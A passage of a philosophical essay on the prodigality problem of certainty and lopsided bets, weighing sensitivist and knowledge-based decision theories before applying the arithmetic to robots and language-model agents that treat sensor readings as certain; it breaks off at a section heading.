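If this condition fails, the person does not know p. It is the break-even condition for a lopsided bet, written as odds. Either a large loss or a tiny gain can make it fail.

Weatherson's example is Darja, who read in a reliable book that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June 1914. She enters a quiz that pays $50 for the right date and nothing for a wrong one, and the rules let her look up the answer first. Suppose she would pay one cent to avoid the effort of looking it up. Compared with looking it up, answering from memory leaves her a cent better off if she is right and $49.99 worse off if she is wrong. The odds are 4,999 to 1, so she should look it up unless her chance of error is below one in 5,000. Weatherson concludes that she does not know the date, though she could lose only a modest prize.

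He admits he has no clear intuition about whether Darja knows the date. He starts from the judgement that she should look it up, and argues that the best explanation is that she doesn't know it. A critic could agree that she should look it up but say that she knows the date and still has a small chance of being wrong, which is enough to make checking worth a cent.

People easily confuse high stakes with long odds because the two usually occur together, since large losses tend to hurt out of proportion to their size. High stakes are also hard to define. Hawthorne and Charity Anderson later argued that there is no easy way to say which choices have them once people have more than two options.

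### Splitting the bet

We can separate stakes from odds by dividing one ruinous bet into many small ones. Suppose you can win 10,000 if it is 9:55 and lose 10,000,000 if it is not, counting both in units of utility. Now divide this into a million bets on the same proposition, each of which wins 0.01 or loses 10. The odds are 1,000 to 1 in every case. If the chance that the clock is wrong is one in a hundred, the large bet is worth

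10,000 × 0.99 − 10,000,000 × 0.01 = −90,100,

and each small bet is worth a millionth of that, or about −0.09.

Under one rule for when certainty lapses, you doubt the clock only when you could lose more than 1,000 on a single bet. Under another, you doubt it when the odds are longer than the evidence supports, which here means longer than 99 to 1.

| | One large bet | A million small bets |
|---|---|---|
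| Gain if it is 9:55 | 10,000 | 0.01 each |
| Loss if it is not | 10,000,000 | 10 each |
| Total value at a doubt of one in a hundred | −90,100 | −90,100 |
| Rule based on the size of the loss | refuse | accept all |
| Rule based on the odds | refuse | refuse all |

Under the rule based on loss, you refuse the large bet and then accept the same risk in pieces. The small bets do not spread the risk, because they are all about the same clock and you lose all of them if it is wrong.

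The natural fix is to count everything you already stand to lose on the same proposition. You would then accept a hundred small bets, on which you could lose 1,000 in total, and start to doubt the clock at the next one. This limits your losses, but the first hundred bets were already bad, worth about −9 together. You would also have to keep track of everything that depends on the clock being right, including choices that nobody presents as bets.

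Blamey (2010), in *When Do I Get My Money?*, proposes that evidence can make a proposition certain at low stakes but not at high ones. Two people who have settled a small bet may therefore still have private doubts, because they are certain enough for that bet but not for a larger one. Blamey argues that such degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But if someone calculates the stake separately for each bet, she can stay certain through a series of small bets while her total loss grows without limit. The theory needs some way of adding up stakes that rest on the same proposition.

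The odds rule passes the test, but a sensitivist cannot adopt it as it stands. Weatherson compares the odds of a bet with how probable p is on the person's evidence. Greco's believer has credence 1 before the doubt arises. If he puts that credence into Weatherson's condition, the left side is 1 divided by 0, so no finite odds are long enough to make him doubt. He can use the rule only if the probability comes from something other than his current credence.

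He could instead use a fixed ratio and stop taking p for granted whenever a choice risks more than, say, 50 times what it might gain. He can apply this rule without knowing how likely he is to be wrong, and splitting a bet does not change the ratio. But he would still accept, without reconsidering p, a bet that risks 49 to win 1. If his real chance of error were one in twenty, each such bet would be worth 0.95 − 2.45 = −1.5 on average. A fixed ratio protects him only if it is low enough for his least reliable certainties, and a ratio that low would make him reconsider nearly everything.

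### Doubt without new evidence

Huey learns nothing about dice from Scrooge's offer, yet his credence that the die will land on an edge rises from 0. Many philosophers think that a reasonable person's credences change only in response to evidence. Isaac Levi, whose work on belief is otherwise similar to Greco's, explicitly denied that practical considerations should have this effect on which possibilities a person takes seriously.

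Greco's reply is that people rule out most possibilities to make thinking manageable. They may need evidence to decide how likely an edge is, but they do not need any to start thinking about it. This reply works best if the rest of a person's opinions stay in proportion. If K is the proposition that the die lands on a face, the new credences should satisfy

P_new(X given K) = P_old(X).

In the dice game, the credence in a six given that the die lands on a face is 1/6 before and after Huey speaks. The doubt adds a possibility without changing what he thinks about the others.

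The critic can still ask whether credence 1 was reasonable in the first place. If Huey's evidence about dice justifies a one-in-a-million doubt now, it justified the same doubt before Scrooge arrived. Greco has to say that the earlier certainty did not measure the strength of Huey's evidence. Certainty of this kind is useful for someone with limited time, but then a credence of 1 doesn't indicate how much doubt a person ought to have.

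Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, instead proposes that the evidence itself changes. Parveen is in a restaurant and glimpses an old friend, Rahul, who she thought was living in Italy. Ordinarily, his presence would be part of her evidence, and she could simply decide whether to greet him. Suppose she can bet either that Rahul is there or that two plus two is four, and wins $50 if the claim she picks is true. She should clearly bet on the sum. But if Rahul's presence were still part of her evidence, it would have probability 1, and both bets would be equally good.

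Weatherson concludes that the game removes Rahul's presence from the player's evidence. Her doubt then has a basis in her evidence, but only because of that removal. Anyone who finds it strange that a bet can change a credence will probably find this conclusion at least as strange, since it implies that a quiz can change what a person has seen.

### Dangers that nobody mentions

Scrooge names the possibility that would ruin his victims, but most dangerous choices come without such a warning. Suppose Weatherson's host is certain that her guest has no peanut allergy and serves the peanut dish because it tastes slightly better. She has made a lopsided bet on his health, but nobody offered her a bet and she never considers that he might be allergic, so a sensitivist has to say that she remains certain.

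She could notice the danger by asking what would happen if she were wrong. But her expected-utility calculation gives her no reason to ask, just as it gives an agent who is certain of the time no reason to check a second clock, so something outside the calculation has to prompt her to ask.

Greco relies here on the mental shortcuts that determine which possibilities people treat as live. These shortcuts plausibly respond to some dangers, since most people become nervous without needing an argument when asked to bet their lives. But they developed for familiar situations and may not respond to an unfamiliar danger or a loss that arrives slowly. Whether a sensitivist avoids ruin therefore depends on how good his shortcuts are, and expected utility does not help him choose better ones.

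If knowledge is interest-relative, we can criticise the host even if she notices nothing. In his 2012 paper, Weatherson argues that someone who is ignorant of the odds of a choice, or mistaken about them, can lose knowledge while keeping her belief. The host can therefore stop knowing while she remains certain. This argument led Weatherson to abandon his earlier suggestion that knowledge depends on interests only because belief does.

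That explains what is wrong with serving the dish, but it does not stop her from serving it. She feels the same as a host who knows that her guest is safe. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, treats belief as taking something to be settled, except in special cases, such as when the stakes are high. Such an exception protects only someone who can tell that she is in a special case.

### Buying high and selling low

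If certainty comes and goes with offers, a trader may be able to profit from the changes. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if it is 9:55 and nothing otherwise. While you are certain that it is 9:55, you value the ticket at 100, so you buy it from a trader for 99.90. The trader then asks whether you would bet your life on the time. The question lowers your credence to 0.99, and you refuse. You now value the ticket at 99, so you accept when the trader offers you 99.10 for it. You have lost 0.80 whatever the time is. If your certainty returns once you stop thinking about the clock, the trader can do it again.

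This happens because you value the same ticket differently before and after the question. If you expected the question, you might take the doubt into account from the start and pay no more than 99. But then you would be considering possibilities that your certainty was supposed to let you ignore.

The odds rule would also prevent the loss. Buying the ticket for 99.90 risks that amount to gain 0.10, and odds of 999 to 1 are too long if the clock has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong. You would therefore pay at most 99 and sell for anything above 99, just as someone with a steady credence of 0.99 would. Certainty could still save you some thought when the odds are short, but it would not change which tickets you buy or sell.

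Greco thinks people can probably be exploited in ways that would be impossible if they had steady credences just below 1 in everything they believe. This is a fair point about how people think, but it does not show that thinking this way is reasonable. Someone who found out that she was losing 0.80 at a time would have good reason to change her habits.

### How much doubt should return?

Whether Huey should play the dice game depends on how much credence he gives to the edge once he takes it seriously. The break-even point is about one in 20 million. At one in a million he should refuse, and at one in a billion he should accept and expect to gain almost a nickel. The rule that keeps his other opinions in proportion allows any amount of doubt, so sensitivism needs a further rule for how much doubt he should have.

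When Greco stops being certain that the party starts at 8, he could fall back on weaker evidence, namely that you said so and how often you are right. In the earlier example, this gives him a credence of 0.95. But he can do this only if he remembers where his belief came from, and few people remember how they came to believe that dice land on their faces. And if the stakes were high enough to make him doubt which words he heard, he would need still weaker evidence.

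Weatherson gives a more precise rule in *Evidence* for a simple case. Someone is offered a bet that wins 1 if p is true and loses 100 if p is false, and it is unclear whether p is part of her evidence. If it is, the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, p has probability 0.9 given the evidence she does have, so the bet is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Weatherson suggests averaging the two values, which gives −4.05. This is less than 0, the value of declining, so p does not count as evidence here and she should decline.

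For any gain g, loss L and doubt d given the rest of the evidence, p stays in the evidence when the average is at least 0:

[g + (1 − d)g − dL]/2 ≥ 0.

This simplifies to d ≤ 2g/(g + L), which is twice the break-even doubt. In Weatherson's example, p would remain evidence at any doubt up to about 0.0198, compared with a break-even doubt of about 0.0099. The rule therefore lets the person accept some bad bets, such as one worth about −0.5 given the rest of her evidence when her doubt is 0.015. But the rule depends only on the odds, so splitting a bet makes no difference, and if she has any doubt, she will refuse once the loss is large enough compared with the gain.

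Weatherson says the average is barely better than arbitrary on its own. He supports it by imagining a game between the person and an ideal interpreter, who decides what her evidence is so as to make her choice rational. They agree if p is evidence and she takes the bet, or if p is not evidence and she declines it. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that when players in certain games of this kind are slightly unsure of the payoffs, they should settle on the less risky outcome, which is also the one the average picks out. Weatherson thinks their result applies because people do not know exactly what their evidence is, and so do not know exactly what each choice is worth.

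His calculation still needs the 0.9, the probability of p given everything else. Ralph Wedgwood has proposed that people keep both practical credences, which cover only the live possibilities, and theoretical credences, which rule out little or nothing and reflect how well the evidence supports each possibility. Greco doubts that theoretical credences are worth keeping if they play no part in planning. But a person who has just stopped being certain needs to know how much doubt to have, and she could get that from her theoretical credences. If she has to keep them for that purpose, certainty saves her much less effort than Greco hoped. If she guesses on the spot instead, whether she takes a ruinous bet depends on how good the guess is.

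## Can a decision theory based on knowledge avoid the problem?

A sensitivist avoids a ruinous bet because the offer changes what she believes. Many philosophers who think people should act on what they know cannot give this explanation, because they hold that what a person knows does not depend on how much she could lose. On their view, the participant in the jelly bean study still knows when Caesar was born after she hears about the electric shock. If everything she knows has probability 1, she should answer. To avoid that result, these philosophers have to change how knowledge determines probabilities.

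### Two versions of the theory

Let E be everything an agent knows, and let u(A, s) be the utility of action A if the world is in state s. Knowledge-based decision theory requires the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

EU(A) = Σ P(s given E) × u(A, s),

where the sum covers every possible state. There is more than one candidate for P. As Goldschmidt explains in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories*, John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley tentatively proposed using the agent's own credences, with probability 1 for whatever she knows. Another version uses Williamson's evidential probability, which does not depend on how confident she feels.

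The choice matters for Greco's man in the tin foil hat, because only the evidential version corrects his mistake. Suppose the hats cost 10 and a Martian attack would cost him 1,000. He does not know there is no conspiracy, because he is sure there is one. If his credence in it is still 0.999 given everything he knows, the hats have a net expected value of 999 − 10 = 989 on the subjective version, and he should buy them. If his knowledge gives the conspiracy a probability of only one in a billion, their net expected value is almost −10 on the evidential version, and he should keep his money.

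Neither version helps with lopsided bets, because both give probability 1 to whatever the agent knows.

### Knowing that one knows

In 2005 Williamson considered requiring more than knowledge when more is at stake. A person might need to know that she knows something, or even to know that she knows that she knows it. Schulz's *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* develops this into a decision theory. A person's level-1 knowledge is everything she knows, her level-2 knowledge is everything she knows that she knows, and so on. When only a carrot is at stake, she conditionalises on her level-1 knowledge. When her house, her job or somebody's life is at stake, she conditionalises only on what she knows at a higher level. Fewer propositions then have probability 1, so she again gives some weight to the possibility of error.

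This works only if people can know things without knowing that they know them. Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, gives a model in which they can. You count the people in a lecture room and get 350, which is exactly right. With a crowd this size you could easily have been off by 5, so you know only that there are between 345 and 355 people. For all you know, there are 355. But if there were, your count would be off by 5 and could easily have been off by 10, so you would know only that there were at most 360. The range at level 2 (what you know that you know) is therefore 340 to 360. By the same reasoning, the range at level 3 is 335 to 365.

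We also need probabilities to work out the value of a bet. Salow matches the possible numbers of people to the number of heads in 40 tosses of a fair coin, with 20 heads standing for 350 people, 21 for 351 and so on. The chance that there are more than 355 people is then about 4%. Suppose each bet wins 1 if a claim about the room is true, and that losses of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 belong to levels 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the value of each bet on Schulz's theory.

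| Claim you bet on | Lose 10 (level 1) | Lose 1,000 (level 2) | Lose 1,000,000 (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 355 people | +1 | about −39 | about −40,000 |
| At most 360 people | +1 | +1 | about −339 |
| At most 365 people | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In the first row, you know the claim but do not know that you know it. Its probability is 1 at level 1 and about 0.96 at the higher levels, so you accept the small bet and refuse the others. Schulz can treat the jelly bean case the same way. The participant knows Caesar's date of birth, but risking a severe shock requires a higher level of knowledge. If she lacks it, the date has a probability below 1 at that level, and she should probably stay silent.

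The last row is less reassuring, because you know at level 3 that there are at most 365 people in the room, and so at that level you would stake any amount on it. In the coin-toss model, there is a chance of about one in 11 million that there are more, so a loss of a billion is far too much to risk for a gain of 1. Schulz can require level 4 for a loss of that size, and level 5 for a larger one, but this doesn't help with propositions that a person knows at every level.

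The theory does not help with Williamson's carrot bet. Removing knowledge from E cannot lower the probability of a logical truth, so the theory recommends taking the bet at every level.

### Do higher levels bring more security?

Some philosophers accept the KK principle, on which anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Applied repeatedly, the principle implies that she knows it at every level. All the levels then contain the same propositions, every cell in the table becomes +1, and the participant should answer the question about Caesar. Schulz's solution therefore requires the KK principle to be false.

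Salow argues that the solution fails even if the principle is false, because a person can gain levels of knowledge without being any safer from error. In one of his examples, each pack holds two parachutes, and a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one is faulty. If both of yours work, you could no longer easily have had a pack with a single fault, so you gain levels of knowledge that your jump is safe. But the angel leaves the packs in which both parachutes are faulty, and only those packs are fatal.

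The same trick works in the lecture room. Suppose a trustworthy oracle tells you that you did not overcount and did not undercount by 1 to 7. There must then be either exactly 350 people or at least 358. Your count rules out 358 or more, so you know that there are 350. You also know that you know this, and so on for many levels, because the oracle has ruled out the intermediate cases, such as 355, in which you would have known less from your count. Salow checks that the announcement does not undermine what you knew from counting. It raises the probability that there are between 345 and 355 people from 91.9% to 94.0%.

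Suppose you are the fire-safety officer and the room may hold at most 358 people. Before you asked the oracle, you knew only at level 1 that the room was within the limit. Now you know it at many levels. Yet on the coin-toss probabilities, the chance that the room is over the limit has risen from about 0.3% to about 2.4%, because the oracle ruled out many safe numbers and no unsafe ones. On those probabilities, the expected value of a bet that wins 1 if the room is within the limit and loses 1,000 if it is not has fallen from about −2 to about −23. But on Schulz's theory, you should refuse the bet before the announcement and accept it afterwards.

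This is a serious objection to counting levels. Rejecting Salow's model of knowledge may not answer it, because a defender needs some model in which the levels differ, and Salow shows that the difficulty arises in several other models.

Schulz has since given up the idea. In *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief* (2021), he imagines Ada, who is leaving for the airport and wonders whether her identity card is in her purse. She needs better information about the purse, and knowing more about her own mind seems irrelevant. Even when a lot is at stake, hardly anyone asks whether they know that they know that they know something. Jie Gao had already raised three objections to Williamson's version in *Against the Iterated Knowledge Account of High-Stakes Cases* (2017).

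Schulz now proposes that higher stakes call for stronger knowledge of the same proposition. Ada may know from memory that the card is in her purse, but her knowledge becomes stronger when she looks again. Stronger knowledge might be better justified, or it might be knowledge that could less easily have been wrong. This change answers both objections. Even if Ada always knows that she knows, looking still improves her position, and the oracle does not make it any harder for your belief about the room to be wrong. But if Ada conditionalises on everything she knows strongly enough for the stakes, each of those propositions still has probability 1, so she will accept any bet on them at that level of stakes.

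### Which losses belong to which level?

The theory therefore needs boundaries between the levels. Suppose that losses of up to 500 belong to level 1. You will then risk 499 to win 1 by betting that there are at most 355 people in the room, even if a 4% chance of being wrong makes the bet worth about −19. For that claim, the boundary should be at a loss of about 24, or higher if the gain is larger or the chance of error smaller. No fixed list of goods can allow for this, and someone who knew the gain and the chance of error could calculate the value of the bet without using levels.

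It is also hard to say when a loss is at stake. According to Heil, Schulz counts an outcome only if it is within the person's view of what might happen. This cannot mean that the outcome is compatible with everything she knows. If it did, a participant who knows Caesar's date of birth would have only a jelly bean at stake, because her knowledge rules out the shock for giving that date, and so she should answer. She therefore has to judge the stakes from a more cautious standpoint before she can tell whether the stakes require that caution.

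Heil's main objection is that Schulz's theory raises the standard for everything at once. In Heil's example, Ronda is choosing between a beautiful campsite hours away and a dull one near home. She packed a hundred things last night while tired, and she turned on the cat's automatic feeder this morning. If the feeder is off and she goes to the far site, the cat will die, which Heil values at −5,000. Each thing she has packed adds 15 at the far site and 10 at the near one. Each thing she has forgotten subtracts 20 at the far site but only 5 at the near one, where she can go home for it.

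The danger to the cat makes this a high-stakes decision, so Ronda has to use her level-3 knowledge. Heil supposes that this gives each packed item a probability of 0.7 and the feeder a probability of 0.99. The far site is then worth

100 × (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 20) − 0.01 × 5,000 = 400,

and the near site is worth

100 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) = 550.

Heil thinks that it is clearly rational for Ronda to go to the far site, and that the theory goes wrong by making her doubt her packing because of a danger to her cat.

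Much of the example's force comes from its numbers. If each item has a probability of only 0.7, Ronda should expect to be missing thirty things, and staying near home looks sensible. The far site is the better choice once the probability for each item is above 0.775, which is a low threshold for something she knows. But Heil is right that the theory gives no reason why a danger to the cat should affect the probability that she packed the coffee.

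### Relying on something without being certain of it

Perhaps people can rely on what they know without treating it as certain. *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (Williamson, 2020) describes outright belief as a disposition to use a proposition as a premise when deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees, and people are usually less willing to rely on a proposition when they have more to lose. On this account, the participant can believe and know when Caesar was born, rely on the date in a pub quiz, and decline to rely on it when she might get a shock.

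Williamson also distinguishes belief from credence 1. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. She gives credence 1 to the coin landing tails at least once, but she does not believe this outright, because she has not excluded an endless run of heads. Her caution would not stop her from taking a lopsided bet against such a run, because she still gives the run probability 0. Williamson's account can explain why someone hesitates to rely on what she knows, but it does not give the possibility that she is wrong a high enough probability to justify refusing the bet.

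Heil tries to supply it with a theory he calls Flexible Fallibilism. In one of his examples, Paul waters his balcony plants when a moisture gauge tells him to and never considers that it might be wrong. In another, Christine is landing an old Cessna in fog. She relies on the plane's altimeter, but she watches for signs of a fault and has a second altimeter on her phone. Heil argues that both rely on their instruments, and that Christine's more guarded way of doing so suits a situation in which a mistake could kill her.

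Flexible Fallibilism expresses the difference with a weight w for each known proposition K. The probability of any proposition X, for the purpose of the decision, is

w × P(X given K) + (1 − w) × P(X given not-K).

This is the formula for Jeffrey conditionalisation, although Heil uses it to make a single decision rather than to learn from experience. When little is at stake, w is 1 and K counts as certain. When a great deal is at stake, w is the probability that the person knows K. If that probability is 0.9 for Caesar's date of birth, answering is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1, and the participant should stay silent. When the stakes are in between, the person may simplify a little, for example by rounding a weight of 0.87963 to 0.88. Ronda can give the coffee a weight of 1 and the cat feeder a lower weight, since only a mistake about the feeder would be serious.

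If the probability P took all the person's knowledge into account, not-K would have probability 0 and the second half of the formula would be undefined. Heil therefore calculates P from a restricted set of knowledge, which includes what people perceive and how reliable their memories and instruments are, but leaves out conclusions that go beyond their evidence. Christine's set includes the altimeter's reading but not her actual height. This gives Heil a way to determine how much doubt there should be, which sensitivism lacked.

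Heil's rule can make a person too cautious because it uses the probability that she knows K, which may be lower than the probability that K is true, since she can be right about K without knowing it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that K is false and a 9% chance that K is true but she does not know it. The rule gives w = 0.9, so it treats the chance that K is false as 10% rather than 1%. It then values a bet that wins 1 if K is true and loses 20 if K is false at −1.1, although the bet's expected value is 0.99 − 0.2 = +0.79.

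Heil could set w to the probability that K is true, as he does in one later example. But the formula then returns the probabilities it started from, and the high-stakes calculation becomes ordinary expected utility with P. Heil considers the simpler view that people should use these probabilities directly and round them when they can. He replies that knowledge still tells people which propositions they may round up to 1, and that his theory preserves the idea that people may rely on what they know. Guidance on rounding would be an advantage, but the amount at stake is a poor guide to when rounding is safe. If a wrong answer loses twenty jelly beans and a right one wins one, very little is at stake, so the participant may give the date a weight of 1 and answer. With a 10% chance of error, however, answering loses an average of 1.1 beans (0.9 − 2 = −1.1).

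The restricted set also makes some facts certain. If Christine's set includes the fact that the altimeter reads 900 feet, that fact has probability 1. If w is the probability that K is true, she would bet her life to win a penny that she read the dial correctly. If w is the probability that she knows K, she can still have some doubt, but only if she can know what the dial says without being certain that she knows it.

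### Keeping a credence in reserve

In Dual Infallibilism, which Heil constructs from work by Elizabeth Jackson and Sarah Moss, the doubt comes from the person's credences. Jackson holds that people have both beliefs and credences, and that they rely on beliefs to save effort when little is at stake and on credences when more is at stake. Moss argues that a credence can itself amount to knowledge. On the combined view, in a pub quiz the participant relies on her belief about Caesar, but when she faces the shock she relies on her credence of 0.9, provided it amounts to knowledge. Answering is then again worth −99.1.

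Heil prefers his own theory partly because Dual Infallibilism offers nothing between these two ways of deciding, whereas a weight can take any value. He also describes a participant whose researcher has put a substance in her coffee that usually makes people slightly less confident. It happens not to have affected her. She still knows the date, but her credence is right only by luck, so it does not amount to knowledge. Heil argues that under Dual Infallibilism she would have to rely on the date itself, treat it as certain and risk the shock.

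It is not obvious that she would. A defender of Dual Infallibilism could say that someone without a suitable credence should decline the bet, or use the best credence she has. Heil admits that luck could also affect the probabilities in his own theory, and he does not regard either objection as fatal. The two theories differ less in what they recommend than in where they place the doubt. Both prevent ruinous bets by using a number below 1 for something the person knows, and in neither theory does her knowing it determine what that number should be.

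### Why base decisions on knowledge at all?

If knowledge has so little influence when the stakes are highest, it may be unclear what the theory gains by including it. Fassio and Gao argue that the theory's defenders have not given a good enough reason. Defenders often appeal to everyday criticism. For example, it seems fair to call Mary foolish for spending all her money, because she did not know that her contract would be renewed. Fassio and Gao accept that knowledge matters in such judgements, but they think a simple rule about acting on what one knows explains them better than a formula for expected utility does.

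Defenders also present the theory as a compromise between credences, which can be as unreasonable as those of the man in the tin foil hat, and objective chances, which may depend on facts that nobody could be expected to know. Fassio and Gao reply with the case of Grace, who is searching the dining room for her keys. She looks straight at them, in plain sight on an otherwise empty table, but fails to take in what she sees. She knows only that she left them somewhere in the room. If there are ten places they could be, the probability that they are on the table, given what she knows, is only one in ten, so according to the theory she should keep searching. Fassio and Gao find this as unreasonable as buying the hats, though they admit that some philosophers disagree.

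The theory can also be hard to act on. Two participants might be equally sure of a date, one because she read it in a sound textbook and the other because she read a misprint. Only the first knows the date, so the theory can recommend that she answer and the other stay silent, even though neither can tell which position she is in.

Heil answers part of the challenge by distinguishing the roles of the rule and the theory. The theory determines which actions are rational given what a person knows, and the rule requires her to rely on that knowledge in reaching her decision. An action is fully rational only if it meets both requirements. Everyday criticism of how people reason can therefore support the whole view, even if the formula alone does not explain that criticism. But this does not show that the formula should give known propositions probability 1.

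Goldschmidt offers a more promising way to meet the challenge. He points out that a rule against acting on reasons one does not know does not by itself imply that anyone should maximise expected utility. He represents a person's knowledge by the set of states it leaves open, and asks how her preferences should change as that set grows or shrinks. He proves that a list of conditions on these preferences yields Hawthorne and Stanley's theory. The proof gives anyone who accepts the conditions a reason to accept the theory, and it lets critics look for the condition at fault.

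This method makes the prodigality problem easy to see. On Hawthorne and Stanley's theory, two actions are equally good if they have the same results in every state the person's knowledge leaves open, however much they differ in other states. Suppose the participant may either take a free jelly bean or win one by naming Caesar's date of birth, with a shock if she is wrong. If she knows the date, the theory ranks the two options equally, but almost anyone would take the free bean. Heil traces the theory's mistake about the shock to just one of Goldschmidt's conditions, which he labels K7.

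Goldschmidt's work is the best answer to Fassio and Gao so far, because it replaces a loose appeal to the importance of knowledge with conditions that people can accept or reject individually. But the theory it supports recommends answering for the jelly bean. Nobody has yet given Flexible Fallibilism a similar foundation, and Heil leaves open whether it improves on a theory that uses reasonable credences without mentioning knowledge.

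## What happens when an artificial agent is certain of its sensors?

The pilot in Heil's example is certain of what her altimeter reads but not of her altitude. Artificial agents also act on instrument readings, and an agent that confuses a reading with the fact it indicates will accept lopsided bets on that fact. The philosophers who discuss the prodigality problem write about people. Extending the problem to machines is an inference from the arithmetic, which involves only a credence, a gain and a loss.

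Suppose a maintenance robot can open a tank without draining it first. This shortcut gains 1 if the tank is empty and loses 10,000 if it is full. Before looking at the gauge, the robot gives each state a credence of 0.5. The gauge is right 99.9% of the time, whether the tank is empty or full, and it now reads "empty".

### From a reading to a credence

Computer scientists usually model such an agent with a partially observable Markov decision process. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the agent has credences over the possible states of the world, receives sensory evidence about the present state, and chooses by expected utility. To learn from a reading, it needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. The robot's model gives the reading "empty" a probability of 0.999 if the tank is empty and 0.001 if it is full.

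Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, give the general rule for a state that stays fixed while the agent gathers evidence. The credence in each state is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability, in that state, of every reading so far. The robot has one reading, so the products are 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995 for an empty tank and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for a full one. Dividing each by their sum gives credences of 0.999 and 0.001. The shortcut is then worth

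0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.001,

and the robot refuses it. Its doubt is about ten times the break-even doubt of 1/10,001.

A second robot has software that records "the tank is empty" as soon as the gauge reads "empty". It therefore has credence 1 that the tank is empty, values the shortcut at +1 and accepts it. Both robots conditionalise and maximise expected utility, but the first conditionalises on the gauge reading and the second on the tank being empty.

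Only the robot with some doubt has a reason to check, as with Greco's second clock. If an independent gauge of the same quality also read "empty", the robot's doubt would fall to about one in a million and the shortcut would be worth about +0.99.

The first robot's certainty about the reading does no harm here. A loose wire might turn "full" into "empty" on the way to the processor, but the robot can allow for this by lowering the 99.9%. Its observation model then covers everything that can go wrong between the tank and the processor.

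### How false certainty gets in

The rule multiplies probabilities, so a state that is given a probability of 0 at any point stays at 0. A designer can introduce that 0 without deciding to make the robot certain.

An agent can become certain of its sensors through a deterministic observation model, in which each state allows only one reading. In a task that Sin and colleagues use, an agent lifts four cups to find the one hiding a red cylinder. If it lifts cups 1 and 3 and does not find the cylinder, their probabilities drop to 0, and cups 2 and 4 get one half each. This is correct in a simulator, where lifting a cup always shows what is under it. But if a designer models a real fuel gauge in the same way, a reading of "empty" has probability 0 when the tank is full, so one such reading makes the robot certain that the tank is not full.

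Suppose three more gauges then read "full", and each is right 99.9% of the time. The table shows each robot's credence that the tank is empty, assuming both robots model the new gauges accurately.

| Readings so far | Robot that allows for errors in the first gauge | Robot with a deterministic model of the first gauge |
|---|---|---|
| "Empty" | 0.999 | 1 |
| "Empty", then one "full" | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Empty", then two "full" | 0.001 | 1 |
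| "Empty", then three "full" | about 0.000001 | 1 |

Like the agent that was certain of the clock, the robot in the last column has to conclude that all three new instruments failed, although it puts the chance of that at one in a billion. A designer could add an alarm for readings this improbable, but it would be separate from the updating rule. If the robot modelled all the gauges as deterministic, the first "full" reading would give both states a product of 0, and the rule would require dividing by zero.

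False certainty can also come from leaving something out of the model. Suppose that one gauge in a thousand is stuck at "empty" whatever is in the tank, but the robot's model leaves this out. The robot takes ten readings from the same gauge, all "empty", and treats them as independent evidence. Its probability that the tank is full falls to about 10⁻³⁰, so it values the shortcut at almost +1. If the model included stuck gauges, that probability would still be about one in a thousand, because a stuck gauge would read "empty" all ten times anyway, and the shortcut would be worth about −9.1.

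This robot is certain that the gauge is not stuck, which makes it almost certain that the tank is empty. More readings from this gauge only make it more confident, and no reading from any other gauge can make it suspect that this one is stuck, because its model does not include that possibility.

Rounding can erase a small doubt. After two gauges agree, the robot's remaining doubt is one in a million, which a program that stores credences to four decimal places rounds to 0. More precise storage only delays the problem. The 64-bit format most programs use for numbers cannot distinguish 1 from 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, which is roughly the robot's credence after six independent gauges agree. Six contrary readings should then bring the credence back to 0.5, but a program that has stored it as 1 will keep it at 1.

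Rounding is the easiest of these faults to fix, for instance by storing the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability. A designer can replace a deterministic model with one that includes the gauge's measured error rate. Omissions are harder to fix because nobody can list every way an instrument might fail.

### Agents that store no credences

The robot's designer could open its program and find the 0. Many agents whose behaviour comes from training have nothing so easy to find. A large language model, which learns to predict text, contains billions of numbers, none of them labelled "credence that the tank is empty". Calling such an agent certain may only mean that it acts as a certain agent would, taking the shortcut however much it stands to lose. This description is still meaningful. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the rule of maximising expected utility specifies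 which acts to choose, but not how the agent arrives at them.

We can test whether it is useful to attribute degrees of belief to language models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts to ask for either a probability or a decision. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones.

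The inferred belief can vary between runs of the same trained model, however. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A language model controlling the robot might therefore be nearly certain about the tank in one run and doubtful in the next, even if the gauge reading is the same.

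An agent can also act as if it were certain when it is not. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that must stop when their budget runs out, and so cannot lose more than they have left. In one example, an AI assistant chooses between a moderate and a very detailed answer. The moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20, so it is worth 7. The detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so it is worth 4.5. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and only one answer left to give, it can lose at most 10 either way. The moderate answer is then worth 8 to it and the detailed answer 9, so it gives the detailed one.

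The first robot would behave similarly if its own losses stopped at 500, for example because its owner would then scrap it. With a credence of 0.999, it would value the shortcut at 0.999 − 0.5 = +0.499 and accept, although its owner could still lose 10,000. An observer could not distinguish it from the robot with credence 1 from this choice alone, but could do so by offering to sell each robot a second reading. The robot with capped losses should pay about 0.5 for it, and the certain one nothing.

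### How overconfident are learned agents?

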